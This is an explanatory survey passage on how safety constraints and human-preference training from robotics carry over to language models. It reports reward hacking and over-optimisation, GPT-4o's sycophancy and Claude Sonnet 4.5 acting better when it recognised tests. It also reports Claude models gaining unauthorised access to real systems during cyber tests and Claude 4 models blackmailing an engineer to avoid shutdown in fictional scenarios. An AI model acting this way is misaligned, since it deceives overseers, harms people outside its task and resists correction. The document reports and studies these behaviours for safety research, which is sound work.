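1. A labeller marks each answer as safe or unsafe. A safe answer poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. She ranks the answers by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, with positive scores for unsafe answers and negative scores for safe ones.
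4. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward while a Lagrange multiplier holds the average cost below a limit.

The researchers wanted every answer to stay within the limit, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they applied the limit to the average instead. Many safe answers can therefore offset a very harmful one, as with the average limits for robots.

Dai's group trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. On the group's own test prompts, people judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers harmful and 2.45 per cent of the final model's. The final model also led the original by 364 Elo points in human comparisons of helpfulness, which means that people would prefer its answer about 89 per cent of the time.

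Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels more consistent. Labellers agreed on 69.00 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53 per cent of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

The researchers also replaced the multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as judge, none balanced the two goals as well as the multiplier did. The weights were widely spaced, so the test shows that a good weight is hard to guess but doesn't rule one out. The experiments covered only single answers. The researchers recommend extra checks before and after the model responds, much like the filters engineers add to robots.

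*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a version with one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other successors, including SafeDPO, which replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised learning. That paper's own method does not change the model's weights and instead balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

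*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) returns to the kind of task that robots face by treating a conversation as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with no fixed end. The state is the conversation so far, the action is what the model writes next, and later rewards count for less. Evaluators compare two interactions for helpfulness and harmlessness, and judge whether a single interaction is harmless. The interactions can differ in length from one round of training to the next.

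Their two algorithms use no reward model. They calculate the difference in reward between two interactions from the share of answers favouring each one. For example, if preferences follow the logistic formula and 73 per cent of answers favour one interaction, its total reward is about 1 higher than the other's. One algorithm uses these differences to estimate the advantage of each action, and the other uses them to estimate which small changes to the policy would improve it.

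Liu and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge to the best policy that meets the limit on average, and that the work grows only polynomially with the accuracy demanded. Earlier work without a reward model had proved only that training settles at a point where small changes no longer help. The proof assumes that the formula linking rewards to choices is known and that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. It also assumes a finite set of states and actions, with a separate parameter for every combination. A language model shares its parameters across all conversations, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

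### The mix of training signals in 2026

Human comparisons are now one signal among several, but Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says developers still buy them in large quantities. Labels were cheap in Christiano's experiments, but Lambert's example of a smaller contract today costs about $500,000 for weekly deliveries over six weeks. Developers want labels on answers from the model they are training or a closely related one, for the same reason that Atari agents needed fresh labels. Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

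A language model can also make the comparisons. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles and a model uses them to judge which of two answers is less harmful. People then contribute mainly the text of the principles, as with the constitutions for robots. Lambert notes that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models because collecting human labels is difficult.

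For some tasks, a program can check the answer. It can rank a correct solution to a maths problem above a wrong one, or check that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. These checks serve the same purpose as the true score in Atari and are incomplete in the same way. The check on the poem, for example, doesn't measure whether the poem is good.

Developers don't disclose how much each signal contributes. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference labels in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no one has released an open model with all its human preference data and an account of how they collected it.

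## How far do the findings on safety and satisfaction hold for language models?

Developers disclose little about how they train their largest language models, so most of the open evidence comes from small models, often with a program in place of human raters. The rest comes from what companies publish about their own products. This section compares five findings from robots and games with that evidence.

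| Finding in robots and games | Status in language models | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising a learned reward too hard backfires | Confirmed | It also happens in methods without a separate reward model |
| Fresh labels during training help | Confirmed in small models | The gains shrink with each round |
| Separate harm labels beat one overall label | Confirmed for the consistency of the labels | Consistent labels don't guarantee a safe model |
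| Labels on several qualities beat one | Confirmed, but changed in form | A language model can write the list of qualities |
| Praise is a poor sign of safety | Confirmed, and more serious | Training on praise can itself cause harm |

### Optimising a reward too hard

Stiennon's group found that people liked a model's summaries less once the penalty for drifting became too weak. Hiring people to repeat that test at every strength of optimisation would be expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced them with a reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this large "gold" model supplied the preferences, and a smaller reward model learned to imitate it. The researchers could then optimise the smaller model's score and use the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

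The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For the simplest method, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, Gao's group fitted the curve

gold score = d(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score reaches its peak of 1 at d = 2 and is back to 0 at d = 4. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) interprets the gap between the two scores as the extent to which the policy exploits quirks of the reward model.

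Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO's results also get worse as the model moves far from its starting point, and that the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

The penalty for drifting helps. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced it with a bonus for keeping answers varied and trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Training with the usual penalty stayed stable, but with the bonus the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely, and limiting the size of each update didn't prevent this. The other two models drifted about as far without collapsing immediately, so a developer can't assume that a distance that was safe for one model will be safe for another.

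A reward model can also fail despite looking accurate. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows in theory that errors among the highest-scoring answers matter far more than errors elsewhere, because optimisation concentrates on those answers. If the reward model scores these answers wrongly, the trained model may perform acceptably while it stays close to the original model, but its win rate collapses as it moves away. Robometer, which could barely distinguish the requested drawer from the wrong one, had the same weakness.

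### Fresh labels

In Atari, agents did not exploit a reward model for long if labelling continued. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this remedy on a language model with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the current model gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one, and a much smaller reward model learned from these choices. The language model then trained on the smaller model's reward.

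Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth round with every method tried. For most methods, the gains were small after the third round. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the newest labels. This fits McKinney's experiment with the simulated runner, in which reward models trained mostly on clips of good running couldn't guide an untrained runner.

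Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for each round. A language model that had learned to exploit an early reward model often failed to recover in later rounds. Restarting from the original model each round avoided this but also discarded what the model had learned.

The gold model in this experiment labels consistently, and its labels are correct by definition because it sets the standard. The result therefore shows that fresh labels can correct a reward model's errors, but it doesn't cover raters' errors, such as when Christiano's evaluators approved the fake grasp.

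Evidence from larger models is more limited. In *Preference Data*, Lambert cites research in which labels on a model's own answers, or those of a closely related model, worked better than popular datasets that pool answers from many models. He adds that the need for such labels is not well documented. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that several recent studies favour learning from a model's new answers over DPO's approach of learning from a fixed set, but argues that the fixed-set approach is still worth developing.

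### Harm labels and other separate qualities

Dai's labellers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. This is good evidence for separate harm labels, though people who agree on a label can still overlook the same danger.

Lin and Brown object that methods like Safe RLHF require someone to separate task from safety in advance. They also tried their own method for mixed labels on a language-style task, but only as a proof of concept.

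In a 2023 study of long answers to questions, Wu and colleagues divided the labels further. Annotators marked irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to detect each kind of fault. The language model received many of its rewards partway through an answer, for example after each sentence, instead of one reward at the end. It gave better answers than a model trained on overall preferences, and the researchers could change its behaviour by changing how much each reward model counted.

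That comparison changed both the number of qualities and the number of rewards per answer at once. The apple-peeling robot needed both a score for the whole peel and ratings of each half-second, which suggests that both changes matter.

Detailed feedback of this kind takes more work to collect, and Lambert reports that researchers have explored it less than ordinary comparisons. Developers often discard the detail they do collect. Some ask labellers to rate how much better one answer is on a five- or eight-point scale, but keep only which answer was preferred when they train the reward model. As in Seaquest, the labels then don't show whether an improvement was slight or large.

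Newer methods use written criteria, which a language model can draft. In *Chasing the Tail*, a model compares two answers and turns each difference into a criterion. It repeats this with better and better answers, so that the later criteria separate good answers from excellent ones. In Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), a person watching the robot handle toast had to think of "hygiene". A language model can list criteria much faster, but as in FPL, any quality missing from the list goes unmeasured.

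### Praise and the GPT-4o update

In the DLR experiment, the thumbs-ups people gave when prompted were almost unrelated to how safe they later said they had felt. No robot learned from those answers, but a chatbot has learned from similar ones.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version's answers flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and the company believes that the update's changes together weakened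 the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users' approval then misled the company a second time. In a small trial before the release, people seemed to like the new version, and the results of automatic tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. It has since said it will block a release over problems of this kind even when user trials go well.

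OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Kanwal and Tran offer a way to understand this by describing preferences as layers that can conflict, from immediate wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to values. A thumbs-up given seconds after an answer mostly reflects immediate wants. For example, someone who is furious with her manager may enjoy being told to resign tonight, but regret having resigned a month later.

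The incident can't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, examine the mechanism on its own. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Starting from the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β, they prove that

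change in rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

where A is 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, r is the learned reward, and both the covariance and the average are taken over the original model's answers. Training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average value of exp(r/β).

Suppose a user believes that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, and the original model agrees with her 20 per cent of the time. Raters slightly prefer agreement, so agreeing answers score 1.5 and corrections score 1. Training raises the rate of agreement to 40 per cent with β = 0.5, and to 65 per cent with β = 0.25. The same training would add fewer agreeing answers if the original model already corrected people reliably. If it had agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the rate would rise to about 3 per cent with β = 0.5 and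 7 per cent with β = 0.25.

Comparing average scores isn't enough to rule out the problem. Suppose instead that every correction scores 1, while 95 per cent of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5 per cent, the especially charming ones, score 3. Agreement then averages only 0.15. With β = 1, training lowers the rate of agreement from 20 to 15 per cent. With β = 0.5, training favours the charming answers more strongly, and the rate rises to 42 per cent. A developer who tested only the gentler training, with β = 1, would conclude that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

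Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tested. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising. Like a safety limit for a robot, this sets an acceptable level and otherwise changes the policy as little as possible. It does not reduce the sycophancy already present in the original model.

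### Where the comparison breaks down

A sensor can measure the force of a collision, but people have to judge how harmful a text is, and they often disagree. DROPJ's two labellers rarely disagreed about danger. Dai's labellers disagreed on about a third of their safety comparisons, but their task was harder because they sometimes had to decide which of two harmful answers was worse. A limit on average cost works the same way mathematically for chatbots and robots, but a chatbot's cost is much less certain.

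In other ways, text is easier to make safe. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a robot's mistake may be irreversible, and that a content filter can't undo it. A slow safety check may be useless to a moving robot, but a chatbot can usually wait for it.

Raters can also see whether a robot has dropped the toast, but they often can't tell whether a proof is valid or whether a summary of a contract has left out an important clause. Lambert notes that a preference label shows only that one answer is better than the others, and all of them may be wrong. Raters also tend to favour long answers and certain kinds of formatting, and the opening words can influence their choice too much. White lines exposed the fake grasp, but there is no fix that simple for a long argument. A program can, however, check the answer to some maths and coding problems.

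People who rate an exoskeleton have to walk in it, but the preference data for the most popular language models comes from professional workforces, and a labeller who approves a piece of medical advice won't be following it. Asking users instead brings back the problem with GPT-4o. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since she may prefer the ones that agree with her. Neither arrangement collects ratings from third parties. If someone asks a chatbot whether to cut off contact with her brother, the answer can affect him but he doesn't get to rate it, like the visitor whose chair the robot brushes past.

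A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which none of the robots or game agents in these studies appeared to do. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on the company's tests for misaligned behaviour, but had recognised that it was being tested and behaved much better when it did. Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal that it has recognised a test, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to monitor activity inside the network.

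### Agents bring language models closer to robots

These differences are largest for a chatbot that gives one answer at a time. Many language models now work as agents that run programs and use other software over many steps, so they share several of the difficulties found in robotics. An early action may matter only much later, a reward for intermediate steps can distract the agent from its task, and a mistake during training or testing can do real damage. Some harms also become easier to measure. For example, a computer system can record an agent's unauthorized login as clearly as a sensor records a collision.

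In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their cybersecurity skills. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In both cases, the testers had switched off the models' usual safeguards against cybersecurity misuse.

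Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This is much the same fault as that of the home robot that brushes past someone's elbow because it earns points only for the delivery. The misconfiguration was also a failure of safe exploration, because it let the models make mistakes in the real world that they should have made in a simulation.

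Methods that limit or block a robot's actions therefore suit language-model agents better than chatbots. A filter can stop an agent from logging in to a machine it has no permission to use, much as a control barrier filter keeps a robot arm away from a person's face. But it can't detect whether an email the agent is allowed to send will mislead the reader. Agents' longer tasks also give a rater more to check, which widens one of the differences between robots and language models.

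### Which alignment training carries over?

Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models left a gap when the models acted as agents. Almost all of the data for teaching harmless behaviour consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The models behaved well in conversation, but in fictional scenarios where they could act on their own, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

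*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to close this gap. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and measured how often it then chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in such scenarios.

| Extra training | Approximate amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
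| The same kind of scenario, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice differed most from the test, because the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it, while in the test the model has to act. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test. It also gave the best overall result on a broader, automated audit of the model's behaviour.

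Training on scenarios like the test was less reliable than the table suggests, because it didn't reduce misaligned behaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a problem without removing it. Sonnet 4.5 also recognised when it was being tested, which makes its good scores even harder to interpret.

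The explanations in the advice appear to account for most of the reduction in misaligned actions. Claude wrote each answer and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without this revision, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent. In DROPJ, by contrast, a reason changed only the strength of a label.

Two other kinds of training carried over. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although few if any of the stories concerned anything like blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The second kind of training added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the test scenarios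 improved faster.

All of these results come from one company's models and from fictional dilemmas. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it.

Lindsey, writing seven months later, is more pessimistic. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the experiments in May show that training on carefully chosen text can carry over to very different situations, while Lindsey's assessment suggests that most alignment training still doesn't.

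### Does it survive in a robot?

Some sense of which requests are harmful might also transfer in the other direction, from language models to robots, because a vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a language model. But the usual kind of VLA produces only movements, so it couldn't refuse in words even if it recognized a harmful request.

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested two VLAs on five simulated kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove. They kept each task the same but added either a harmless or a harmful reason to the instruction, stating the harmful reasons with three degrees of openness. One model, π0.5, completed 97 per cent of the tasks when the reason was harmless and 95 to 97 per cent when it was harmful, however openly the harm was stated.

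The other model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of the 560 runs in which the instruction included a reason, whether the reason was harmful or harmless, because it couldn't handle the extra sentence. A test with only harmful reasons would have made it look perfectly safe.

The researchers then checked whether the models could still distinguish harmful from harmless instructions internally. They trained a simple linear classifier on the activity inside each network and measured how often it ranked a harmful instruction above a harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the language models and vision-language models from which the two VLAs descend, the classifier scored almost 1. Robot training lowered the score:

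| How openly the instruction stated the harm | Drop in OpenVLA-OFT | Drop in π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Stated as a fact | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Announced bluntly | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The loss was largest where the harm was only implied. Separate filters that read the instruction before the robot acts had the same weakness. They caught most of the openly harmful requests but missed most of those that only implied harm, although people recognised the harmful purpose in the large majority.

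Despite its lower score, the robot model may still hold the information in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. A classifier that looked only at which words appeared also scored 0.97 or higher, so the original models' scores may partly reflect vocabulary. The experiment also measures whether a model can distinguish harmful purposes, which is necessary for refusing but not sufficient. Whether a trained habit of refusal would survive robot training is still unknown.

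Some researchers teach refusal during robot training rather than rely on inheritance. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe tasks with unsafe ones that need the same movements. Karne and Balaji report that VLAs carry out both kinds. *HazardArena* therefore tests training on equal numbers of ordinary and refusal demonstrations, as well as a separate model that can make the robot hold still. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) uses recordings from real robots to provide training data for rejecting harmful instructions.

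Anthropic's experience with agents supports this approach. Safety training based on chats didn't prepare Claude for using tools, so there is little reason to expect it to prepare a robot for moving objects. Mixing general web data into robot training doesn't seem to be enough either. π0.5 was trained on such a mix, and it kept most of the distinction for blunt requests but lost much of it for implied ones.
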